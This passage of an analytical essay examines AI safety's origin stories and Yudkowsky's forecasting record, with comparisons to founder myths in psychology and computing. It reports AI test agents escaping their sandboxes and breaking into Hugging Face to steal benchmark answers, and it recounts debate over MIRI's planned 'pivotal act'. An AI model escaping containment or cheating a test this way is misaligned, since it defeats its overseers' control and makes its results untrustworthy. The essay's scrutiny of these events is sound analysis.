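The record on method and dates is much worse. The fullest criticism of it is Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He wrote most of it after Yudkowsky published an essay suggesting that humanity was almost certainly doomed and could at best "die with dignity". Garfinkel argued that people should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He called his examples "cherry-picked" and said a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky.

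*Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Truthdig's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, opens with a harsher list. The original passages are milder than these summaries, but they still give wrong dates.

| Critics' version | What Yudkowsky wrote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In 1996 he declared that the singularity would happen in 2021 (Truthdig) | Computing speeds, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power "match in: 2021" | Wrong, as a calculation |
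| Nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010 (Truthdig) | In 1999, that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and that extinction or superintelligence would eventually follow | Wrong about the arrival; he gave no date for extinction |
| His team would build a superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010" (Truthdig) | In 2001, the same words, after a range of 2005 to 2020 | Wrong, even on the wider range |
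| The economy could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week (Garfinkel) | In the debate with Hanson, that this "doesn't sound right" except at the very end, after some years of slower progress | Untested |

The blogger Laurel Papworth quotes the passage behind Yudkowsky's date of 2021. In it, he supposes that machines with human-level ability take over computer research, so that each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before and the intervals shrink to nothing. He added that he would like to get there sooner. Bostrom was more careful with this kind of extrapolation in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* He thought that Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, would lose credibility well before computers reached any absolute physical limit.

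Defenders can say that some of the dates were targets. In his plan from 2000, Yudkowsky said his target of 2010 was "not the most likely date". He once explained that he did not "project" a date, and that he thought he would have a reasonable chance of finishing in 2005 if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year. But the 2001 forecast gives a probable date, and a message from that year suggests he meant it. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, on the Extropians' list, someone who is probably Yudkowsky keeps a range up to 2020 but calls 2025 "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity".

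Yudkowsky was also wrong about the method. In the plan, he wrote that a self-improving AI would take a tremendous amount of brilliant programming, and he rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. Today's systems come from fairly simple learning methods and enormous amounts of computing power and data. He also wrote that a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding to build. He soon dropped that view, and by 2005 he was looking for a few brilliant people to carry out his own theory.

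By the time of the debate that he and Hanson later published as a book, Yudkowsky pictured a small team with some deep new insights going into a basement and building an AI that could reprogram itself. He argued, among other things, that a small improvement in design can matter enormously, since human and chimpanzee brains have mostly the same design but only humans do science. Hanson put more weight on computing power and a system's knowledge. Garfinkel thinks recent progress fits Hanson's view better, though he concedes that Hanson also praised Cyc, a project that was far from deep learning and now looks like a dead end.

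A reader who had followed Yudkowsky since about 2003 disagreed with much of this. The reader found Flare, a programming language the Singularity Institute had planned for building AI, ludicrous even at the time. But Yudkowsky had said only that learning systems would be extremely dangerous and hard to make safe, not that they couldn't work. The reader also thought deep learning fitted his general picture. A short, general program can now take over whole fields of research, and small changes to it can greatly change what it can do, whereas Hanson had expected many specialized systems.

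The reader is right that Yudkowsky was closer than Hanson on generality. But the description fits Yudkowsky's views in 2008 much better than his views in 2000, when he argued against simple principles and heavy computing. Garfinkel's reply that nobody had built anything significant on Yudkowsky's designs also seems fair, since Yudkowsky had expected a successor to one of them to let a small group create general AI.

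Events since 2022 have supported part of Yudkowsky's case, although Garfinkel observed that many researchers no longer found arguments for a sudden jump compelling. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported that progress at Anthropic had sped up, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research, and thezvi's *AI #194* says that many people then made large changes to their forecasts. This partly supports the idea that AI can speed up its own development, but it is happening in companies with vast amounts of hardware, which counts against the idea that it would happen in a basement.

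Both lists of failures also leave out a success. In the same plan, Yudkowsky proposed starting an AI industry with tools that would make software cheaper to write, beginning with an intelligent debugger. He thought source code was AI's natural domain. Programming did become one of the first kinds of skilled work that AI agents did well, although they were not built on his design.

### That it would be catastrophic

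Bostrom has a better early record than Yudkowsky on the orthogonality thesis, a premise that most of the case for catastrophe depends on. Yudkowsky had argued that it would be good to let a superintelligence choose its own morality. Bostrom replied on the Extropians' list on 6 December 1998 with an early version of the thesis, which Yudkowsky accepted only some years later. Anyone who wants to reward foresight about the danger, and not just about AI, should probably start with Bostrom on this point.

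Part of the prediction has now been tested. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped from their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broken into the company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a benchmark. In *AI #178*, Zvi Mowshowitz (who writes as thezvi) called this misalignment "of exactly the type LessWrong has been worried about for a long time". That is a fair description of the agents' methods, since they completed a task in a way their makers had tried to block. But Wiener and "Concrete Problems" had also described machines that pursue a stated goal in ways nobody wanted, so the credit doesn't belong to LessWrong alone.

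Christiano and Wiblin (2026) say in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. But it lacked what would have made it a catastrophe, because the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who used to favour a focus on more immediate harms, told the Post that serious risks were now clearly within sight, but that human extinction still seemed to him a step too far (Reporter.gr).

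A forecast of human extinction can never be confirmed, because nobody would be left to confirm it. Every such forecast is either pending or wrong, which makes people who predict extinction hard to judge fairly and equally hard to check. Even Yudkowsky's failed forecast about nanotechnology is a less direct test than it seems. The technology he feared did not arrive, so his date was wrong, but his claim that it would destroy humanity remains untested. Garfinkel still finds the case informative because Yudkowsky was then, as now, far more confident than others that a new technology would soon bring disaster.

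People in this community also disagree enormously about how likely a catastrophe is.

| Who | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Garfinkel, 2022 | A low-to-middle single-digit percentage for existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, 2026 | Above 10 per cent for human extinction within a decade |
| Paul Christiano, 2026 | About a coin flip for an AI takeover, if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could |
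| Yudkowsky, 2022 | Near certainty that misaligned AI kills everyone |

Hubinger's figure comes from *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter. The estimates cover different events and periods, so they are not strictly comparable, but they differ by far more than wording could explain. A reader who decides to trust "the community" still has to choose which of its members to believe. Sara Hooker, who runs an AI start-up, asked where the 10 per cent came from, and the correct forecasts about investment and programming do not explain it.

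### What a mixed record is worth

One critic of Garfinkel's review thought that he had judged Yudkowsky, a pioneer, by the wrong standard. The critic argued that breaking new ground is very different from forecasting next year's events, that "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that most people with cleaner records had them because they had never made a large claim. The critic advised readers to correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and to rely on him mainly to identify ideas that deserve attention.

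Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but replied that people also need to know whether the risk is 5 per cent or 99 per cent. A funder who is certain that AI will soon kill everyone has little reason to spend money on preventing pandemics, but one who puts the chance at 5 per cent has plenty of reason to. The two sides' advice suits different jobs, since a researcher looking for a neglected problem should read the pioneer, while someone dividing a budget needs a probability estimate and should consult other sources too.

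The same discussion included a comparison with nuclear war. Suppose someone had said in 2020 that there was a 50 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their own estimates, though not to anywhere near 50 per cent. Garfinkel pointed out that this would not show that the early warner had judged the probability well. He later added that people can be early because they are too confident and reach a conclusion before the evidence justifies it. Being early is therefore evidence of both insight and overconfidence.

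Garfinkel also acknowledged that his main claim, about how much to defer to Yudkowsky, needed more support than he had given it. In hindsight, he would have explained how he chose his examples, and he might have dropped one about the use of a theorem on rational choice. He had first meant to say that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career, but he wasn't sure he could defend this, so he called the examples cherry-picked instead. He still thought they showed a substantial bias towards dramatic predictions. This seems right for Yudkowsky's predictions about dates and methods, but there is too little evidence to tell whether it is right for his predictions about the danger itself.

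### Why remembered successes prove little

How much a success shows about foresight depends on how people hear about it, as a small calculation with invented figures illustrates. Suppose a group has a 20 per cent chance of being a reliable forecaster. A reliable group gets a bold prediction right 60 per cent of the time, and any other group 20 per cent of the time.

If the group makes one call and it is right, the chance that the group is reliable becomes

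(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 ÷ 0.28, or about 43 per cent.

Now suppose that the group made five independent calls, and we hear only that at least one was right. A reliable group manages this about 99 per cent of the time (1 − 0.4⁵). But an unreliable one manages it about 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), because five attempts give it plenty of chances to be lucky. The calculation is now

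(0.2 × 0.99) ÷ (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.67), or about 27 per cent.

The same kind of success that more than doubled our confidence now barely raises it. We would learn far more from knowing how many of the five calls were right. If exactly one was right, the chance falls to between 4 and 5 per cent, and if three were right, it rises to about 63 per cent.

A history written after the event usually resembles the case of five calls. The historian knows what happened, looks for people who predicted it, and quotes the sentence that came true. The same people's other predictions are left out, as are those of people who were wrong about everything. Quoting Good on the intelligence explosion without his guess that it would happen in 1978 omits a failed prediction in this way. Matthews's memory of the 2015 conference may be similarly selective.

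A critic's list of failures has the opposite fault. With the same invented figures, hearing only that a group got at least one of five calls wrong lowers the chance that it is reliable from 20 per cent to about 19, because even reliable groups are often wrong. Garfinkel's examples are stronger evidence than that if they were the main beliefs behind Yudkowsky's work at each stage, but Garfinkel decided he couldn't defend that claim.

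The calculation also assumes that the calls are independent, but several of Yudkowsky's depended on his belief that a small team could make very fast progress. Calls that share an assumption tend to succeed or fail together, so five of them give fewer chances of a lucky hit than five independent calls would. A remembered success is therefore stronger evidence of foresight than the 27 per cent figure implies, though no stronger than the 43 per cent figure.

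The remedy is to collect predictions before looking at which ones came true. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied predictions of when AI would arrive in this way, using databases that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had helped to compile at the Singularity Institute, whose own people had the most to gain from a flattering selection. Public attention is also selective. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, observes that some of the most extreme views of the risk were the ones that reached the general public that September.

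Forecasters should also say in advance what would count against them. thezvi warned in November 2026 that if 2027 passed without a transformation, some people would say that everyone who had thought one possible was discredited. He compared this with the 2016 American election, when Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a real chance while others were almost certain that he would lose. If Trump had lost, Silver would have deserved to lose only a little credibility. The same reasoning applies to anyone who gave a moderate probability, but much less to someone who was nearly certain.

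### How the choice of origin changes the claim

Starting the field with Yudkowsky gives it a record of foresight going back about a quarter of a century, but that record includes his early mistakes. His website asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name. It is reasonable to disown what one wrote at twenty, but in his TED talk he counted his work on alignment from 2001, when he expected transhuman AI around 2008 or 2010. If the record starts in 2001, it includes that forecast. If it starts later, it leaves out *Creating Friendly AI*, and even a start in 2003 would include another of his early mistakes.

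A record that begins with *Superintelligence* in 2014 avoids these errors but is less impressive. Deep learning had taken off two years earlier, so expecting rapid progress took less foresight than it had in 2000. Much of the book also argues conditionally, describing what would follow if a machine had certain abilities and goals. That argument is less likely to be proved wrong than a list of dated predictions, but it is also harder to count as a successful forecast.

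Including Turing, Wiener and Good would extend the record to three quarters of a century, but it would also add Good's forecast of 1978 and Wiener's mistaken forecast of a depression. Good also wanted to build an ultraintelligent machine early, which is nearly the opposite of what Yudkowsky now advises. More importantly, all three are dead. Their success may be a reason to read their arguments, but citing them does not make a living researcher a better forecaster.

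Matthews's version in effect starts in 2015, with the people he met and the forecasters who came later. It lacks the prestige of the early warnings, but most of the people in it are alive and still forecasting, so anyone can record their predictions now and check them later.

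## How each choice of origin lends or costs legitimacy

Tracing AI safety back to Alan Turing, who expected machines to take control, can make the worry more respectable. A minister who hears of Turing's view may well listen for longer, even though it adds nothing to the evidence about today's machines. People may choose a starting date for this benefit, or they may simply believe the date is right and benefit without having planned to. Historians of other disciplines have also struggled to tell these motives apart, and some have found better evidence than anyone has yet found for AI safety.

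### Founders in other disciplines

In *The History of Psychology* (1991), Hilgard, Leary and McGuire describe an "origin myth" as a story supposed to show how past people and events were the founders and precedents of something current. They cite the psychologist Franz Samelson, who in 1974 examined his colleagues' habit of naming the French philosopher Auguste Comte as a founder of social psychology.

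Harris's *Whatever Happened to Little Albert?* summarizes Samelson's objection to counting Comte as a founder. Doing so suggests that psychologists have spent about a century working towards what they want now, a well-developed science of behaviour, and it hides what really determined the course of their research. Samelson accused no one of fraud. He thought such stories were largely a by-product of teaching, because teachers have to explain a specialty's concepts, give it a tradition and attract students, a point he paraphrased from a 1968 encyclopedia article by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn.

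Harris thinks the same process explains what happened to "Little Albert", an infant whom the psychologist John B. Watson taught to fear a white rat by having someone strike a steel bar behind the child's back. Watson reported the experiment in 1920, and within a year a textbook falsely listed extra objects that Albert feared. Later textbooks added a teddy bear, his mother's fur coat and, in some cases, a happy ending in which Watson removed the fear. Behaviour therapists cited the case in the 1960s to support their theory of phobias, and in the 1970s Martin Seligman cited a slightly altered version to support a rival theory. People could have made these changes without lying, since they tend to remember a classic study in the form that fits what they already think.

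Mistakes last longest when everyone relies on one history. Gordon Allport's account in a 1954 handbook became social psychology's standard reference, according to *A critical gaze and wistful glance at Handbook histories of social psychology* (Lubek and Apfelbaum, 2000). Allport named an 1898 study by Triplett as the field's first experiment. *The Truth About Triplett (1898), But Nobody Seems to Care* points out that it was not the first, and that most textbooks have repeated the claim anyway. AI safety has no history with that kind of authority. Disagreement among its historians confuses newcomers, but it makes a mistake like the 2005 date for MIRI's founding easier to catch.

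Social psychology also has a more recent founder, Kurt Lewin, a German-born psychologist who worked in America. Billig's *The myth of Kurt Lewin and the rhetoric of collective memory* examines how English-language textbooks describe him. Many say that he "is considered" the father of the subject, without saying who considers him so or whether anyone disagrees. The textbooks cite sources for nearly everything else but seldom cite a historian for this claim. They also omit Lewin's objections to the controlled experiments and statistical comparisons that fill the rest of their pages. Billig describes an earlier study of French textbooks, which found that older ones discussed Lewin's research at length without calling him the founder, while many recent ones call him the founder but don't discuss his research.

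Accounts of AI safety's founders also leave out some of their views. People quote Good on the intelligence explosion but omit his wish to build an ultraintelligent machine early. Most short accounts of the Singularity Institute omit its original aim of building superhuman AI quickly. Both omitted views would embarrass someone who now cites these founders as authorities. We would expect this pattern if people selected views deliberately, but Lewin's case shows that ordinary textbook writing can also produce it.

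Some historians think every history of a discipline confers legitimacy to some degree. In *Epilogue*, the closing chapter of a volume on such histories, Graham, Lepenies and Weingart (1983) list many uses for them, including strengthening a particular approach, glorifying great scientists and identifying a new discipline. They group most of these uses under "legitimation". *Why Disciplinary Histories Matter*, a chapter in a later book, goes further and argues that telling a discipline's past always legitimates some traditions above others. If that is right, a history's benefit to its author shows nothing about the author's motives, because a sincere history would also benefit somebody.

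A discipline's historian may also be helping to build it. A 1962 survey found that Edwin Boring's history of experimental psychology was the main textbook in three quarters of undergraduate courses on the subject. Later scholars complained that he had defined the field too narrowly and had relied on a misreading of Wilhelm Wundt, one of its pioneers. Hilgard and colleagues report the defence that this criticism does not do justice to his work in building up the discipline. Muehlhauser was in a similar position in 2012, but he told his readers about the conflict of interest.

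### How computing chose Turing

The best-documented case is that of Alan Turing, who is also one of the candidates for AI safety's origin. *Why Did Computer Science Make a Hero Out of Turing?*, published in Communications of the ACM, uses the internal records of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American society for computing professionals, to show how the society's most important prize came to be named after him.

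In the 1950s a few influential members, including John Carr, Saul Gorn and Alan Perlis, wanted to connect programming with modern logic. An important source was a 1952 textbook by the logician Stephen Kleene, which retold Turing's 1936 paper on the "universal machine", an imaginary device that could carry out any computation given the right instructions. By the end of the decade Carr and Gorn were using the universal machine to explain why a function built into hardware could equally well be written as software. Programmers had already worked this out in practice, without help from logic, but Turing's theory gave them a framework for it and made programming look more like a science.

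In August 1965 the ACM's programme committee proposed an annual "Allen M. Turing Lecture", misspelling his first name. One committee member, Anthony Oettinger, had known Turing. A year later Lewis Clapp, the chair of the awards committee, who had been looking into what other professional societies did, recommended that the ACM give awards because doing so "enhances its own image as a professional society". He suggested naming the award after an early luminary, such as John von Neumann or Turing. The first Turing Award went to Perlis, a former ACM president and a close colleague of Carr and Gorn.

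Few people in computing knew much about Turing at the time. The article suggests the committee may have passed over von Neumann because people associated him with hardware, or because Carr, Gorn and Perlis disliked his conservative Cold War politics, but labels this as speculation. Clapp's recommendation is much firmer evidence. He wanted an award to improve the society's image and was apparently willing to name it after either man.

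Nothing in the records suggests that anyone thought the history was false. Carr and Gorn had used Turing's machine in their own work for years and had good reason to admire him. They believed the history and also found it useful, and its usefulness seems to have decided when and how the ACM honoured Turing. AI safety's histories may likewise be both sincere and strategic.

Successive groups can also use the same founder to support different programmes. An article in Communications of the ACM compares Turing with the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. In the early nineteenth century, the Prussian minister Wilhelm von Humboldt needed a symbol for German mathematics and chose Gauss. Felix Klein, who was building up the mathematics department at Göttingen, later presented Gauss as a model for joining pure and applied work. After the Second World War, a group of French mathematicians valued him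 for his abstraction, and after digital computers arrived, others rediscovered him as a great calculator. Each portrait had some basis in Gauss's work. Wiener's work is varied enough to be used in the same way.

### What each origin offers, and to whom

Starting the history with Turing and Wiener gives the field scientific standing. This is most useful to someone like Russell, who has to persuade other computer scientists that the problem belongs to their discipline and did not come from science fiction or an internet forum. Turing's name is so effective with them partly because the ACM named an award after him in the 1960s. The disclosure of his wartime codebreaking, a 1983 biography and the celebrations of his centenary in 2012 then made him famous with the wider public. A safety researcher who quotes Turing therefore draws on a reputation that another profession built, partly for its own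 purposes.

This origin has the further advantage that nobody alive can claim authority from it. Academics who want to work on alignment without accepting Yudkowsky's views can trace their work to Wiener rather than to MIRI. But anyone who reads further will find that Turing seems to have looked forward to some of what the field wants to prevent. An opponent can also ask why the field has so little to show if scientists have known about the problem since 1950. Hardly anyone worked on it for the first fifty years, but saying so brings the later founders back into the history.

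Starting with Bostrom and Oxford gives the field academic standing and is convenient for people who write papers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) traces the idea of alignment as a preventive agenda, separate from making AI more capable, to works that Bostrom published in 2011 and 2014, followed by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, and then "Concrete Problems". Yudkowsky's texts of 2001 and 2004 would be the obvious earlier candidates, but a self-published document would be an awkward founding text for Navaie, who works at Lancaster University and is proposing a code of research standards for journals, funders and laboratories. There is no sign that Navaie considered Yudkowsky and decided against him. An academic looking for something to cite will usually find Bostrom first, which is close to what Samelson meant by a by-product of teaching.

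Starting the history with Bostrom hurts the field's legitimacy with most academic readers less than the other origins do, but it ties the field's reputation to one philosopher and to his Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. It also lets critics easily trace the field back to the Extropians, because Bostrom defined existential risk by reference to transhumanist aims.

Yudkowsky's version lets him claim to have been first, and so to have a say over what the field is for. If AI safety began as an attempt to stop a superhuman machine from killing everyone, then making chatbots more polite or reliable can look like a distraction from the real work. In "AGI Ruin" he came close to treating the way he started as the standard for who could do that work. Being seen as the founder also strengthens his call for a halt, because a warning that the field will not succeed in time sounds more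 convincing from the person who started it than from an outsider.

Tracing the field's origin to Yudkowsky most benefits MIRI, his publisher and campaigners for a pause. It also associates them with everything else he has said and done, including his plan of 2000 and his failed forecasts. The more credit he gets for interesting people in superhuman AI, the harder it is to avoid giving him some of the blame for the companies now trying to build it.

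### The request about Vinge's title

A reader's comment under Muehlhauser's 2012 narrative is the most direct evidence that anyone wanted to present the history for effect. The reader asked him to describe Vernor Vinge as a professor of computer science as well as a novelist. The reader explained that the extra title would probably help a lot, because a major reason for dismissing AI risk was apparently that it sounded "straight out of science fiction".

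Vinge was a professor, so the reader was asking for the more useful of two true descriptions. The reader openly gave a reason, though, that had nothing to do with historical accuracy. This is the same kind of evidence as Clapp's recommendation to the ACM, but much weaker, because Clapp chaired a committee that could act on the recommendation and the reader could only make a request.

Muehlhauser doesn't seem to have followed the suggestion. The current text still introduces Vinge as a novelist, although Muehlhauser changed other phrases that readers had objected to. Not all of his readers were trying to make the story more respectable. One wanted him to include more science fiction writers, such as Saberhagen. But Muehlhauser did give some weight to credentials. His pages on Hanson and Bostrom list their degrees, and for Bostrom he also quoted a passage about an award, translations into more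 than 21 languages and over 470 interviews.

Muehlhauser's stated reason for the longer timeline that followed was to reduce unwarranted hero worship, which had more to do with his own community than with sceptical outsiders. A list of early scientists serves that purpose well because it shows LessWrong's readers that Yudkowsky had predecessors. It also makes the field look more respectable to everyone else. Muehlhauser's public explanation is believable, but it doesn't rule out that he was aware of this second benefit.

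### The disputes of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a large model acquires most of its abilities. He warned in a public post that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew more than a hundred million views within a day, and over two dozen members of Congress said that something needed to be done. Many people who had never heard of AI safety now wanted to know where it had come from, and critics already had an account of its origins to give them.

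Eight days later the blogger Ian Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, argued that nobody can judge the warning realistically without understanding the people behind it. He says the loudest of them come from a twenty-five-year-old internet subculture whose members believe they think more clearly than everyone else. Its alumni work in the AI companies, the safety institutes and the foundations that decide what "AI safety" means. If the same circle issues the warnings, checks them and funds the checking, outsiders have little reason to take the result on trust.

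*Rationalists* (Kleske, 2026), a critical introduction to the rationalist movement, calls Yudkowsky its founding figure and describes the movement in religious terms, with his essays as scripture, the danger from AI as the creed, and a winter ceremony with songs and speeches about extinction as the chief ritual. Kleske also traces the ideas of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to the same subculture, which would make the rationalists responsible for the danger as well as for the warnings.

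Most of the comparison with religion has little bearing on whether the warnings are true, since people who sing together can still be right about a danger. Kleske's more serious point is that members who leave may lose their whole social world, which could discourage them from disagreeing in public. Their estimates of the risk vary enormously, which suggests that they disagree quite freely about that, but this is weaker evidence about whether they would publicly criticize the people who employ or fund them.

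Duncan's question about who does the checking is fair, and there is better evidence on it than the history of a subculture. Navaie searched ten alignment papers for any independent check of the main claim, such as a replication by other researchers or an outside audit. None of the ten cited one. The sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone, so the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Even so, the finding is a direct reason to want more outside scrutiny of alignment research. It suggests a remedy, unlike a complaint about someone's origins, and it would apply equally if the field had begun at a government laboratory.

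An argument from origins doesn't apply well to Coxon. He had worked on the models he was warning about, and he left two months before his shares in the company were due to vest. These facts are better evidence of his knowledge and sincerity than Yudkowsky's early essays are, though they don't show that his forecast is right.

In November 2026, Torres used a new *New York Times* profile of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as further evidence for the case against transhumanism (*The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*). According to the profile, Amodei enthused to a friend in 2007 about Ray Kurzweil's book on the Singularity. Torres summarizes the profile as saying that Kurzweil and Yudkowsky shaped his worldview. Torres is setting up an institute to oppose the TESCREAL ideologies and hopes that young progressives elected in the midterms will listen to it.

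Torres also mentions an article in *The Economist* that called effective altruism the century's biggest idea, and complains that its writers came close to recognizing the transhumanism in the movement but missed it. Much the same ancestry thus appeared within a few weeks as both a recommendation and an indictment. How much an origin harms a field's legitimacy depends a great deal on what the audience already thinks of the ancestors.

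Supporters of the field also argued about its founder, Yudkowsky. Liron Shapira, host of the programme *Doom Debates*, recorded a discussion with Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, who thinks Yudkowsky's public behaviour alienates people her group needs to reach. Shapira replied that this asks too much of the man who "laid the foundation" for the movement, and that its members were in danger of turning on each other.

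Elmore's deeper objection is to what Yudkowsky once intended to do with a superhuman machine. She says he never asked himself whether it was acceptable to try to take over the world by bringing about the singularity. Shapira answered that Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition already took humanity's consent into account, and he thought Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as the work advanced. Elmore found this unlikely. In her account, MIRI wanted its own team to build an AI and then carry out a "pivotal act", a single step that would decisively change the world's situation, such as preventing anyone else from building a dangerous AI.

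They were partly talking about different kinds of consent. A machine that works out what people would agree to under better conditions may respect their interests, but it hasn't asked them, and nobody would have voted on whether to switch it on. Elmore is right about that, and her case is stronger because Yudkowsky, in his plan of 2000, told supporters to be ready to evade regulation. Both sides are guessing about what he would have done later if the work had gone well.

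Founding a field may earn someone gratitude and a fair hearing, but it doesn't make him the best spokesman or give other people a reason to accept his view of consent. Shapira was mostly asking for restraint among allies, which is reasonable, but it would be just as reasonable on behalf of a campaigner who joined last year. The title of founder matters more to outsiders, because a critic who has read that Yudkowsky founded the field will hold his conduct against everybody in it. Elmore's group wants the public to decide whether AI development continues, so the title has become mostly a disadvantage for her.

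Elmore also described a new origin story forming. PauseAI US had brought volunteers to meet their representatives in Washington about four days after Coxon's post, and Elmore found congressional offices far more receptive than before. Shapira remembered a senior aide flatly rejecting the idea of a treaty a few weeks earlier. After the post, the same kind of meeting was about how much money the American AI safety institute should get. According to Elmore, people in Congress now remember September as the month somebody first warned them. She knows they had heard the warning earlier because her own volunteers had been delivering it.

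Dating the field's beginning to September 2026 appeals to members of Congress because, if nobody had mentioned the danger before then, they can't be blamed for ignoring it. Elmore does not suggest that anyone planned this. The two campaigners have an interest in reporting success, but if their account is even roughly accurate, one resignation did more for the field's standing in Washington than any of its historical predecessors had.

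### A test for strategic choice

Readers can test whether an author or organization chose an origin for effect by comparing what it tells different audiences. A strategic writer would likely start with Turing for scientists and with Yudkowsky for his admirers, while a sincere one should give roughly the same origin to everyone. The texts compared should cover the same subject and date from about the same time, since people change their minds. A difference between them suggests strategy only if each origin helps the writer with the audience that was given it.

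A few pairs come close to meeting these conditions.

| Author or body | Origin for one audience | Origin for another | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Open letter for general signature: only the AAAI panel | Attached article for researchers: also cites MIRI's agenda | The letter is very short, and the article was attached to it |
| Russell, 2016 and 2017 | Talk at a MIRI colloquium: Wiener | Talk at a January conference: Turing, then Wiener | Little difference to explain |
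| Yudkowsky, 2022 and 2023 | LessWrong: worked out the dangers without others' arguments | TED talk: "more or less founded the field" | Little difference to explain |
| MIRI's biographies of Yudkowsky | Older text: a decision theorist | Newer text: a founding researcher of alignment | Years may separate them, and the intended readers are uncertain |
| Torres, 2024 and 2026 | Journal article with Gebru: eugenics | Newsletter: Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the Extropians | The newsletter is partly about one man's reading |

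The 2015 letter is the best candidate for a strategic choice of origin. Its organizers wanted computer scientists to sign it, and the material that might have put some of them off was in the longer article. But anyone could read both, and a list of citations is not quite an origin story, so the organizers may just have been tactful about what to put first.

Russell quoted Wiener even at MIRI, where the audience already took the problem seriously, which is some evidence that he did not use Wiener only to reassure sceptical scientists. Yudkowsky makes about equally bold claims to admirers and strangers, which suggests that he believes them. The largest difference in the table is MIRI's change from calling him a "decision theorist" to calling him a "founding researcher", but it is impossible to tell whether MIRI was addressing a new audience or had come to see his role differently.

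Critics should face the same test. Torres gave a longer ancestry in an academic journal than in the newsletter, and the shorter one is easier to use against a living chief executive. But the newsletter was discussing a profile of that executive, so beginning with Francis Galton would have been odd.

The test also needs a baseline, because an author's account can vary for reasons unrelated to the audience. In March 2012 Muehlhauser published two histories on LessWrong, for the same readers. The first was a narrative that concentrated on three living people, and the second was a timeline that he used to argue against crediting a few great men. If one author's emphasis can shift that much without a change of audience, a small difference between a letter and an article is weak evidence that the author tailored the account to its readers.

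The evidence for deliberate choice is therefore thin. These pairs are a handful of convenient examples, and only the 2015 letter and its article date from the same time and cover the same subject. Grant applications and internal newsletters from the same organization in the same year would make a much better comparison, and private correspondence would be better still. The ACM's records are informative because Clapp wrote down why the society should have an award. The Future of Life Institute's emails about whom to mention in its letter might show its reasons just as clearly.
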